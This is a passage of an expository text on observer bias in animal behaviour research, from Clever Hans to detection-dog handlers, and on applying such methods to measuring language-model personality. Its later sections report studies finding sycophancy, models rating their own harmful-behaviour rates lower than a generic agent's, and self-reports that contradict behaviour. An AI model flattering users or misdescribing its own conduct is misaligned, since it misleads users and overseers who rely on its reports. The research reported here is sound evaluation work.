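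A test can also look weaker than it is when researchers study only the dogs that passed it, because those dogs' scores differ less from one another. Suppose puppies' test scores correlate at 0.5 with their later performance, and a programme trains only the higher-scoring half. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among the trained dogs will be only about 0.33.

A programme's own staff may decide which dogs count as failures. At Auburn, staff did not show buyers the dogs they thought had no chance of being bought, and Lazarowski and colleagues counted these dogs as rejected. A senior trainer from the same programme had scored the tests. If that trainer's impression of a timid puppy influenced both its score and the decision not to show it, the test would seem to predict buyers' choices even though no buyer had seen the dog.

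A working-dog programme could avoid these problems by training some low-scoring puppies anyway and hiding the scores from the people who make the final decision. A shelter can't responsibly send home a dog it believes to be dangerous just to check the test. But Marder, McGuire and their colleagues could count false alarms because the shelters they studied were willing to rehome dogs that guarded their food.

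## Experiments on observers: Clever Hans, expectancy and blind recording

The trainer who scored the Auburn puppies' tests worked for the programme that was raising them. A trainer in that position who expects a puppy to be timid may tighten the leash as they approach a strange statue, which may make the puppy hesitate. Or the puppy may walk up normally, and the trainer may record a short pause as a refusal. Psychologists call both errors observer expectancy, but they need different remedies. A stranger who scores a film of the test can correct the record of the pause but not the effect of the leash, because the film will show a puppy that really did hesitate.

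### The horse that watched its questioners

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans seemed to read, spell, do sums and name the day of the week for a given date, mostly by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to think. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which he did not (*Clever Hans*, 1911). For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each test with the answer known.

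| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst mixed the two kinds of test together, so tiredness or a bad mood can't explain the difference. But keeping the questioner ignorant was not always enough. Hans gave the right weekday for four of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four. Hans failed with more remote dates, which the keeper could not work out.

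Pfungst fitted Hans with blinders to find out whether the horse needed to see the questioner. Hans strained so hard to look around them that Pfungst had to classify some tests as undecided.

| Blinders | Correct when Hans could not see the questioner | Correct when undecided | Correct when Hans could see the questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24% of 25 | 72% of 39 | 82% of 44 |
| Large | 6% of 35 | 18% of 11 | 89% of 56 |

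Von Osten counted the undecided tests as ones in which Hans could not see. By that rule, Hans was right 53 per cent of the time with the small blinders, which suggests that he did not need to see anyone, but only 9 per cent of the time with the large blinders.

Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and saw that he bent slightly forward after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. But von Osten might have moved because Hans had stopped, so two observers with stopwatches timed the man and the horse separately. When Pfungst or another practised questioner, Schillings, worked with Hans, the questioner's head usually moved first. Von Osten's movements were so small that the observers recorded this order in most tests in only three of six series.

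Pfungst got more convincing evidence by making the movements on purpose. Hans started tapping whenever Pfungst stooped, even to write a note. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. Hans also stopped giving correct answers when the questioner stood more than four and a half metres away. Von Osten ran most of these distance tests, believing they measured the horse's hearing.

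The people who believed in Hans's abilities had counted his taps correctly. A second person counting from a film, without knowing the question, would have agreed with them almost perfectly. High interrater reliability therefore cannot rule out that the observer is causing the behaviour.

### Detection dogs and their handlers

Handlers of police dogs that search for drugs or explosives often have a suspicion about where to look. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested whether such beliefs affect the results of a search. They asked 18 handlers to each carry out eight searches of rooms in a church with their dogs. The researchers had hidden no drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong. In half the searches, they put up a piece of red paper and falsely told the handlers that it marked a hidden scent. In half the searches, they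 hid sausages or tennis balls to interest the dogs, sometimes at the same spot as the paper.

Handlers reported 225 alerts, with at least one in 85 per cent of the searches. This high rate does not by itself show the effect of belief, because the researchers had led handlers to expect scents throughout and had no comparison group that expected empty rooms. The average number of alerts was about the same with and without the paper, but the paper changed where handlers reported them. According to the passage quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than at the hidden sausages and balls.

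Ensminger and Papet (2011) raise several objections in *Cueing and Probable Cause*. At the start of each day, an experimenter had briefly carried bags of marijuana and gunpowder into every room to make the story convincing, so some odour may have remained. The dogs never searched a room that had not held these substances. They may also have responded to saliva or other traces from earlier dogs, a possibility that *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds* (2023) acknowledges in its own tests.

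Leftover odour could have increased the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain why they clustered at the paper. Traces from earlier dogs could have strengthened the clustering once it began. The paper itself may also have attracted the dogs. The researchers could have checked this by leaving the same paper in the rooms for handlers who had heard nothing about it.

The most serious objection to the study is that nobody filmed the searches. A dog may have sat down at the red paper because its handler slowed or stared there, as Hans responded to von Osten's cues. Or the dog may have sniffed the paper briefly and the handler may have called it an alert. The study can't separate cueing from misreporting, though people often cite it as evidence that handlers cue their dogs.

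In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) filmed 20 professional and 39 amateur teams searching three areas, the last of them empty. They told about half the handlers that exactly two scents were hidden. Amateurs who did not know this searched the empty area for longer, and their dogs looked back at them more often, perhaps partly because the searches were longer. But false alerts were no more common, which seems to conflict with the earlier result.

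However, this experiment barely changed what handlers believed. Half the professional teams missed the scent in the first area, and nobody told them. A handler who knew there were two scents but had found only one would have had good reason to expect another in the last area. Afterwards, the two groups reported similar expectations about that area. The result is therefore little evidence about handlers who are convinced that a scent is present.

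Video makes it possible to distinguish a handler's misreporting of a dog's behavior from a handler's influence on it. For *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings* (2023), two people watched each film and separately recorded whether the dog performed its trained response and whether the handler called an alert. If the handler calls an alert when the dog has not responded, the handler has misreported. If the dog sits at a spot that only the handler had reason to suspect, the handler has probably influenced it. Ensminger and Papet describe another experiment in which two dogs picked out decoys, and the researchers concluded from the films that the handlers had cued the dogs.

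### Scoring the same animals differently

Animals on film can't react to the person watching them, so researchers can use film to study observers' recording errors alone. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, trained veterinary students to record friendly and hostile interactions between pigs, to score how heavily cattle were panting and to judge the behaviour of hens. The students then scored the same animals after receiving different, false information about them. Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024), in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, report that these students recorded more signs of stress when they believed the animals had lived in stressful conditions.

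This is strong evidence of misrecording, because the animals were the same. But the observers were students using methods that require a lot of judgment. A count might be less prone to misrecording than a score for panting, and Keaney and colleagues tested this with a one-minute film of about 200 pigeons. They told some of their students that the birds were starving and others that the birds were overfed. The 81 students estimated what share of the flock was feeding, then each chose two pigeons and counted their pecks.

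The false information made almost no difference to the students' estimates of the flock (half a percentage point), although these required more judgment than the counts. The counts differed by 1.6 pecks a minute, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Keaney and colleagues found a clear difference, of about four pecks a minute, only when they grouped the students by what each said they had expected. Twenty-four students said they had expected the opposite of what they had been told.

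Keaney and colleagues call this a large effect of observer bias, but the students reported their expectations when they entered their data, after watching the film. A student who had just counted many pecks may have been more likely to remember expecting hungry birds. Grouping the students by their answers also loses the main advantage of assigning the stories at random.

The experiment revealed another problem with counts. Pigeons that never fed made up only 10 per cent of the students' observations, but 34 per cent of the pigeons that the researchers picked at random. An observer can count every peck correctly and still get a misleading result by choosing busy birds. Choosing the animals at random before anyone watches the film prevents this.

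### "Bright" and "dull" rats

In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode had psychology students train rats to run a maze. They told some students that their rats came from a "maze-bright" strain and others that theirs were "maze-dull". The rats came from the same population, and the groups differed only in the labels on their cages, according to Journey2Psychology's *The Large Effects of Dr. Robert Rosenthal* (2019). Students with "bright" rats reported significantly faster learning. They also handled their rats more warmly, according to 1Cademy's *Rosenthal and Fode's Rat Maze Experiment*, which takes the experiment as proof that expectations can change how an animal behaves.

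Keaney and colleagues instead cite it as an example of biased recording. Both interpretations are possible, because the same students handled the rats and recorded the results. A rat used to gentle handling may well run better, and a student who expects a clever rat may stop the watch a little early. An automatic timer would have separated these two effects. Any advantage for "bright" rats on the timer would have come from their treatment, and any further advantage in the students' records from misrecording.

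Labels like these are a danger for personality research because they stay the same from day to day. Suppose a group of sticklebacks do not differ in boldness, but half the tanks are labelled "bold", and an observer records two more approaches a day for those fish. The labels alone create a variance of 1 between fish. If each fish's count has a day-to-day variance of 5, repeatability will be 1/6, or 0.17, even though the fish are equally bold. A second observer who reads the same labels may confirm the result.

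### How often biologists work blind

Blind recording means scoring behaviour without knowing the hypothesis, the animal's group or its earlier scores. Gordon Burghardt, who proposed critical anthropomorphism, later reviewed with colleagues how often researchers report blind recording. Their paper, *Minimizing Observer Bias in Behavioral Studies* (2012), examined articles published between 1970 and 2010 in five leading animal behaviour journals. Fewer than 10 per cent reported blind recording or high agreement between independent observers, and 6.3 per cent of the 960 studies were blind. These rates had risen in the same journals by 2020, in some cases substantially.

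Not every study needs blinding. In *Blind trust in unblinded observation in Ecology, Evolution, and Behavior*, Kardish, Mueller and colleagues (2015) found that 248 of 492 recent studies included experiments that an observer's expectations could have affected. Only 13.3 per cent of those 248 reported blinding, though some researchers may have worked blind without saying so.

Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, estimated how much blind recording matters by comparing blind and unblinded experiments in 83 matched pairs from evolutionary biology. The effect was larger in the unblinded experiment in 53 of the pairs. On average, it was larger by 0.29 standard deviations, or about 27 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.025 to 0.55, so the true average difference could be anywhere from trivial to large.

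Observer bias may not account for all of this. The blind studies tended to be larger, with an average sample of 66 compared with 39. Small studies usually reach statistical significance only when they find a large effect, and journals may be less likely to publish results that aren't significant, so small studies can exaggerate effects even when nobody misrecords anything. Holman and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't establish the cause. They also searched thousands of papers by computer and found a higher proportion of significant results in unblinded ones, but no clear difference when they analysed only exact *p*-values.

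Research on ants provides a more specific example. Biologists expect ants to attack strangers but tolerate nestmates. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* (van Wilgenburg and Elgar, 2013) compared blind studies with non-blind ones. Keaney and colleagues report that aggression between nestmates was about twice as common in the blind studies. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar explain that bias is most likely when the behaviour is poorly defined, hard to see or a matter of judgment, and when the observer wants a particular result. For example, one observer may interpret raised jaws as a threat while another does not.

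### Practical defences

A researcher studying Mona and the crate could film every trial and give the films to coders who do not know her, her keepers' ratings or the hypothesis. *EthoCRED* (2024), a guide for studies of how pollutants affect behaviour, recommends replacing the names of animals, enclosures and recordings with codes. The coders should also watch the films in random order. If a coder watches all ten of Mona's trials in a row, an early impression that she is timid can affect the later scores and make her look more consistent than she is. Random order also prevents a gradual change in the coder's standards from looking like a difference between groups or years.

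The people who rate the animals should not be the ones who test them. If the same keeper does both, the correlation between ratings and test results may measure only how consistent that keeper's opinion is. The studies of the Namibian baboons and the Leipzig apes avoided this by using raters who did not know the animals' test results.

Automated tracking, as in the study of mice, also prevents an observer's expectations from affecting each count, provided researchers define a chase and a retreat before they know which animals are in which group. Software that makes more complicated judgments can also be biased, as language models are when researchers use them as judges.

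| Defence | Against influencing the animal | Against misrecording |
|---|---|---|
| The tester does not know which result to expect | Yes | Yes, if the tester also keeps the record |
| The animal cannot see or hear the tester | Yes | No |
| Coders score coded films in random order | No | Yes |
| Software tracks the animal | No | Mostly |
| Different people rate and test | Only if the tester has not heard the ratings | Only if the tester has not heard the ratings |

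*Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* (2026) combined several of these defences in a test of explosives-detection dogs. Neither the handler nor the chief operator knew which box held the target. The handler stood with their back to the dog while the operator watched by video from elsewhere and entered the number of the box the dog chose. The handler learned from a light whether to reward the dog, but only after the operator had entered the choice.

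When researchers cannot blind one stage of a study, they can often still blind another. *Reporting animal research*, which explains the ARRIVE guidelines for animal experiments, asks researchers to state who knew the animals' groups during allocation, the experiment, scoring and analysis. Readers can then judge which errors were possible instead of relying on the word "blind".

### People who know the animal too well

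A keeper who has looked after an animal for years can't set aside what they know about its age, its rank or whether it has bitten anyone. This knowledge can bias a rating, but it is also the reason for asking the keeper. The keeper's tendency to project onto the animal can bias the rating too. Fleming, Wickham and colleagues (2015) describe the same difficulty in a method for rating an animal's whole demeanour, such as how tense or relaxed it looks. Observers need context to interpret the animal, but it can also mislead them.

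In *Insights from the field* (2026), dog handlers said that a dog's response may be so subtle that they have to rely on their experience with that particular dog. An unbiased stranger may miss it. Replacing the familiar person can also change the dog's behaviour. In *You Are Not My Handler!* (2018), nine detection dogs found fewer targets and were more distracted with a second handler, and three did not work for that handler at all. Because the study had only two handlers, the difference may partly reflect their skill, but a researcher could not assume that a stranger would see the dogs' normal behaviour.

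Researchers therefore try to keep the familiar person ignorant of the one fact that matters to the experiment. Handlers can work with their own dogs without knowing where the target is. To find out whether a drug makes chimpanzees less fearful, a researcher could ask Mona's keepers to rate her every week without telling them in which weeks she received the drug. The keepers would still believe she is timid, but that belief would apply equally to weeks with and without the drug.

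This does not work for Mona's lasting personality, because it stays the same from week to week. The researcher instead has to compare the keepers' ratings with something the keepers could not have known or influenced. For example, the keepers could rate Mona before she moves to another zoo, where staff who have not seen the ratings would film her with new objects. If the people coding the films had not seen the ratings either, a match could not come from the keepers' handling of Mona or their memories of her.

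## Questionnaires, observers and behaviour tests applied to language models

Language models, unlike animals, can answer questionnaires about themselves. Researchers put a statement such as "I am the life of the party" in the prompt (the text the model responds to), add a scale from 1 to 5 and record the number the model gives. Most research on the personality of language models has used questionnaires written for people.

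*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 models, now several generations old, with two Big Five questionnaires of 300 and 44 items. The researchers presented each item separately, so that earlier answers could not affect later ones, and recorded the answer on the scale that was the most probable continuation of the prompt. They also told the model to match its answers to one of 50 short descriptions of a person, such as someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli. Combining these descriptions with different instructions and scales gave 1,250 versions of each item.

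Models trained only to continue text did badly. For the largest such Llama 2 model, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.00. The correlation was 0.82 for the version also trained to follow instructions, and 0.90 for GPT-4o. Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that personality measurements are reliable and valid for some models, mainly the larger ones trained to follow instructions.

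By the standards of animal research, that conclusion is too strong. The correlations compare one model's answers under different descriptions, so they show that the model portrays the same character consistently on two questionnaires, but not that it differs from other models. The researchers also compared the Big Five scores with 11 other measures, such as aggression, but these were questionnaires too. They did find that telling a model to show a trait changed the social media posts it wrote, but this tests how well the model follows instructions, not whether its usual answers predict its behaviour.

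### Self-reports compared with behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 instruction-trained models behaved as their questionnaire answers suggested. The models completed a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-control, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some carried penalties. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and sycophancy (the tendency to give way to the user's opinion).

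About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, but only 52 per cent of these ran in the direction expected from research on people. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on their sycophancy.

This is good evidence against using a Big Five questionnaire to forecast how a model will act, but it is limited because Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, comparing its runs under different system prompts (standing instructions), random seeds and temperatures (a setting that controls how much chance affects word choice). This is like testing whether Mona retreats more on days when she seems more fearful, rather than whether she retreats more than Otto. If these settings hardly change a model's behaviour, there is little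 variation for its answers to predict.

The questions may also have been too general, since broad traits only weakly predict specific acts even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour in each task, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. They also compared having models answer the questions and do the task in the same conversation with having them do so in separate ones.

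| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted the models' behaviour about as well as similar questions predict people's, except on stereotyped associations, while the Big Five predicted almost nothing. But the questionnaire may have changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, as von Osten's movements changed what his horse Hans did. The models' sycophancy with the questionnaire in view was unrelated to their sycophancy without it. When the questionnaire and the behaviour tests were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude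 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive overall correlation between self-report and behaviour.

The negative figures for stereotyped associations mean that when a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to show more bias. This behaviour was also by far the most stable. A model can therefore have a lasting tendency that is the opposite of what it reports about itself.

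### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

Even a correct self-report may not reflect self-knowledge. If most models tend to give in when a user disputes a point of law, a model could predict that it would do the same from what it has learned about AI systems in general. Gosling, Kwan and John used photographs to check for a similar problem in ratings of dogs.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran such a control on 12 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, demographic bias and breaking rules while using tools. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each of many academic subjects when the user objected. They then correlated various predictions of these rates with the measured rates.

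| Basis of the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, from a general description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answers about itself, after it saw the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about "capable AI agents in general", after it saw the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after they saw the same questions | 0.35 |
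| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The models did differ in ways a self-report could have captured, especially in the evaluations where they used tools. But even the most informed predictions in those evaluations used only the opening of a long task, so the poor results there may partly reflect how hard such tasks are to forecast.

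Asking about "you" had one consistent effect: the models predicted rates of harmful behaviour for themselves that were, on average, 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent. Search dog handlers were similarly generous in judging their own dogs.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires written for people may fail with language models because they ask about the wrong traits, just as an adjective list for macaques can miss food orientation. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging and adding unrequested detail. One item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Contreras gave each of 25 models from 17 developers every item 30 times, each time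 in a new conversation.

Factor analysis of the 240 items that used an agreement scale produced five dimensions: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They appeared in both halves of the data, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each. Most also remained when Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, although verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

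To compare these scores with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 everyday requests. Then 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the five dimensions.

| Dimension | Correlation between self-report and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 |
| Deference | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 |

The average was 0.09. This study compared models with one another, as ape researchers compare chimpanzees, so it avoids the limitation in the work of Han and colleagues. The result for guardedness is the most informative because people's average ratings of that trait had a reliability of 0.62, so a good self-report could correlate with them at up to about 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

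With only 25 models, the evidence about any single dimension is weak. A true correlation of 0.40 would often fail to reach significance, so the questionnaire may still measure verbosity to some extent. But self-rated verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, which is surprising for a trait so easy to measure.

Contreras took the topics of the items from behaviour but derived the dimensions from the models' answers about themselves. Uher's behavioural repertoire approach would have started from measured acts instead. The models' ranking also changed with the question format. Their ranking on items that described a situation and offered four possible responses was unrelated to their ranking on the agreement scale (correlation −0.07). The dimensions may therefore describe how models answer one type of question.

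### Language models as observers

If self-reports are poor evidence, researchers can ask others to rate the model, as they ask keepers to rate apes. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, created 100 characters by giving GPT-4o a name, an age and a list of traits. Each character talked with 15 observers, who played friends, relatives and colleagues and then rated the character on a Big Five questionnaire. The observers had not seen the list, but they were also GPT-4o.

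The characters' self-ratings matched their assigned traits almost perfectly, at 0.93 to 0.97. This mostly shows that they repeated their instructions. One character, Ethan, was told to be very disagreeable and rated himself 1.7 out of 5 for agreeableness. But when his colleague Jacob asked for advice, Ethan was merely unadventurous and apologised for not being much help. The observers' average rating of 3.0 seems closer to how he behaved.

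People who read some of the conversations also rated the characters.

| Trait | Human ratings and self-ratings | Human ratings and observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The observers did better on three traits and very slightly worse on two. But there were only 16 sets of human ratings, each from two people. With so few, a correlation of 0.63 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.86, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The size of the errors gives stronger support, because the observers' scores were closer than the self-ratings to the human scores on all five traits, both in this experiment and when Huang and Hadfi repeated it with two other models.

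Averaging ratings from more observers helped up to about five to seven observers, after which the gains levelled off. These gains were in how closely the ratings matched the assigned traits and the self-ratings, not in how closely they matched human judgement. Fifteen copies of the same model probably share many errors, which averaging would not remove.

Using different models as judges reduces this problem but does not remove it. Contreras had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rate all 2,500 responses. None rated models from its own company, because earlier research had found that judges favour their own output. The judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.51 on average, far better than the self-reports did. But their ratings of verbosity followed word count much more closely (0.87) than people's did (0.44), so they may have treated verbosity as little more than length.

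On responsiveness, the judges' ratings were also closer to the models' self-reports (0.53) than people's ratings were (0.18). A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against the judges would have thought it worked. Language models may share an idea of what a responsive assistant is like, as keepers may share an idea of what a dominant male is like. The evidence for such a shared idea is thin because it comes from one of five dimensions, with a *p*-value of 0.04 and no correction for multiple tests. On the other four, the judges' ratings had no clear relation to the self-reports.

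Judges can agree closely when the differences are large. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues told models to portray people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and to describe a day at work. Three language models and five psychologists rated 20 of these descriptions, and their average ratings agreed at 0.95. But the characters ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Ordinary differences between two chatbots are probably much harder to judge.

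### An ethogram for a language model

An ethogram of a chatbot might include asking a question before answering, refusing, adding a warning, admitting an error and changing an answer. If the model can operate a computer, the ethogram would also need acts such as running a test, deleting a file and asking for permission. As with Uher's apes, researchers would have to pair each act with a situation. For example, changing an answer after the user objects is sycophantic if the original answer was right, but sensible if it was wrong.

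Counting words is a poor way to recognise acts such as refusal. Contreras tried to count refusals objectively, using a list of typical phrases, but people tended to rate the models that used these phrases more often as less guarded (−0.42). A model can use the language of refusal while helping, or avoid a request without using any of the listed phrases.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) presents an ethogram of 13 AI agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.7 with a body on a small simulated island that held twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The researchers left each agent there for 30 hours without a task. Every hour they put the objects back and started a new session, but the agent kept the notes it had written.

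The researchers watched replays of the runs and listed recurring activities, including building, climbing, laying out patterns, simple sports, experiments and resting. A language model then labelled the transcripts. All the agents began in the same state, but their histories diverged. Eight agents reached the island's highest point. Agent 9 spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes and later bowled a rock at ten of them. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

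These differences look like personality, but the agents' notes may explain them. An agent that happens to make a pattern in its first hour and writes about it may make more patterns after reading its notes. Cloos and colleagues found that deleting the description of a technique from an agent's notes made the agent worse at tasks that needed the technique, so the notes carried skills. To test whether the notes also carried preferences, researchers could give agent 12's notes to several new agents and see whether the new agents also stayed on the ground. The agents' general inquisitiveness is even weaker evidence of personality, because their starting files described them as curious and easily bored. The researchers also ran five agents without that description.

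Some of the labels depended on what an agent wrote as well as what it did. Agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the edge of its galaxy, a pattern it had built, then answered each prompt to continue with a single dot. The ethogram counts this as resting, though an observer who saw only the movements would have recorded inactivity. Animal researchers never have this information, and the questionnaire studies suggest using it cautiously. But the agents' notes about what they had done were sometimes accurate. The record of their positions confirmed that all eight agents that noted reaching the highest point had done so. A model's account of a past act may be more reliable than its account of its general tendencies, particularly if it wrote the account at the time.

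### Stability and blind scoring

Researchers can retest a model thousands of times without it remembering the earlier tests, but high agreement between runs may mean little. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that at a temperature of 0 a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so its answers are almost identical each time. Such agreement is weaker evidence of consistent behaviour than similar results from testing Mona on two mornings.

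Models' answers can be very stable even when they are generated with some randomness. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and answer a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate runs. For five of the six models, scores typically varied by only 2 to 4 per cent between runs. But in four of the five models tested over a longer conversation, scores rose during nine exchanges on neutral subjects. A researcher who gave the questionnaire only at the start of a conversation would have missed this rise.

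Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested seven models with three wordings of the same instructions. The table shows how much of the variation in ADHD scores came from each source.

| Source of variation | Self-ratings | Observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Character assigned | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Wording | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 6.8% | 7.2% |

Wording made little difference here. Character accounts for most of the variation because the researchers chose very different characters, so these figures are weak evidence on whether the models themselves have lasting traits. When the variation due to character is excluded, as an ecologist might adjust repeatability for temperature, differences between models account for about 4 per cent of the remaining variation in the self-ratings and 25 per cent in the observers' ratings.

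Even these figures may be too low, because "everything else" includes differences in how models play a particular character. Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-ratings for the moderate character averaged 15.7 out of 36, with a standard deviation of only 0.8, while GPT OSS's averaged 22.1.

The researchers also ran 18-turn conversations. When models were told to play characters with severe symptoms, their self-ratings hardly changed between turns 6 and 18, but observers' ratings of them fell by 3.5 points. When models were assigned no character, their self-ratings averaged 14.7, while observers' ratings averaged 2.2.

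Stability over months is harder to study because companies change their models. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites older research in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores held steady for about four months and across two versions, though instructions to play a character could still shift them. *CAPE* (2025), a method for testing personality in context, tests smaller changes by varying the temperature, the instructions, the item wording, and the wording and order of the answer options. It also keeps earlier questions and answers in the conversation, which Serapio-García and colleagues had deliberately left out.

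Some researchers have used blind scoring. The language models that rated the ADHD characters did not see the instructions, and the psychologists did not know which character each description was meant to portray. In a comparison of play in three Claude models, Cloos and colleagues removed the models' names from the transcripts before a language model scored them. Blandfort and Pawar, however, told an outside model which model it was assessing. Given the same record of past behaviour, the outside model predicted new behaviour better than the assessed model did (0.28 compared with 0.19), but it could also have drawn on the assessed model's reputation.

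Removing a model's name from transcripts may not make scoring blind, because scorers can recognise its style. Researchers could check by asking scorers to guess which model produced each transcript. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, their scores may still reflect what they expect of each model.

### Which practices have carried over

| Practice | Result so far with language models |
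|---|---|
| Repeated measurement | Works, and is far easier than with animals |
| Blind scoring | Works, though style may reveal the model |
| Ratings by several observers | Promising, but language models may share biases |
| Human personality questionnaires | Consistent answers that hardly predict behaviour |
| Items written for the subject | Consistent answers that predict little except perhaps verbosity |
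| Ethogram | Used in a simulated world, with a language model doing the labelling |

Unlike Mona's keepers, the human raters in these studies were strangers who read only a few texts. Each of Contreras's raters saw only six responses. Programmers or customer service staff who have used a model every day for months could draw on much more experience, including rare failures that a set of 20 requests would not produce. They would also know the model's name and reputation, which could influence their ratings, so researchers would need to compare those ratings with behaviour the raters had not seen.

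The next step after compiling an ethogram would be to derive personality dimensions from the recorded acts, as Forkosh and colleagues did for mice. Researchers could count acts such as warnings, questions and changed answers in many responses from each model, apply the same analysis, and check the result on new requests.

Unlike the study of chimpanzee lifespans, none of these studies tests ratings against later events. A company could ask users to rate several models in their first month and see whether the ratings predicted complaints or serious errors over the next six months. It would have to leave the models unchanged for that time, or the later errors might come from a version the users had not rated.

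## Where the comparison between animals and language models fails

A researcher who returns to the zoo after a year will find the same Mona, even if her behaviour has changed, but a language model's name may be all that has stayed the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that companies update their models under unchanged names. Kaplan cites a study that tested the model offered under one such name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The study may have measured two different individuals once each, although an animal researcher would call the result low repeatability.

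### What counts as the individual

Even on a single day, the individual being assessed could be the weights (the numbers set during training), the weights combined with one system prompt, a persona (a character the model plays) or a single conversation. In an invented example, researchers give two models two system prompts and count how many of ten answers contain a warning.

| | First conversation | Second conversation |
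|---|---|---|
| Model A as a careful pharmacist | 8 | 10 |
| Model A as a cheerful travel guide | 2 | 4 |
| Model B as a careful pharmacist | 7 | 9 |
| Model B as a cheerful travel guide | 1 | 3 |

The same eight numbers give very different repeatabilities.

| Individual | Average scores | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 6 and 5 | −0.27 |
| The persona, whichever model plays it | 8.5 and 2.5 | 0.91 |
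| The model under one system prompt | 9, 3, 8 and 2 | 0.85 |
| The conversation | Eight single scores | Needs a second score from each conversation |

The figure for the model is below zero because the two models have similar average scores and each model's own scores range from very low to very high.

The useful figure depends on the question. A pharmacy choosing a chatbot needs to know how each model behaves under the pharmacy's own system prompt, while a developer studying the effects of training needs to compare models across many prompts. Reporting the 0.91 as evidence that Model A has a stable personality would be a mistake.

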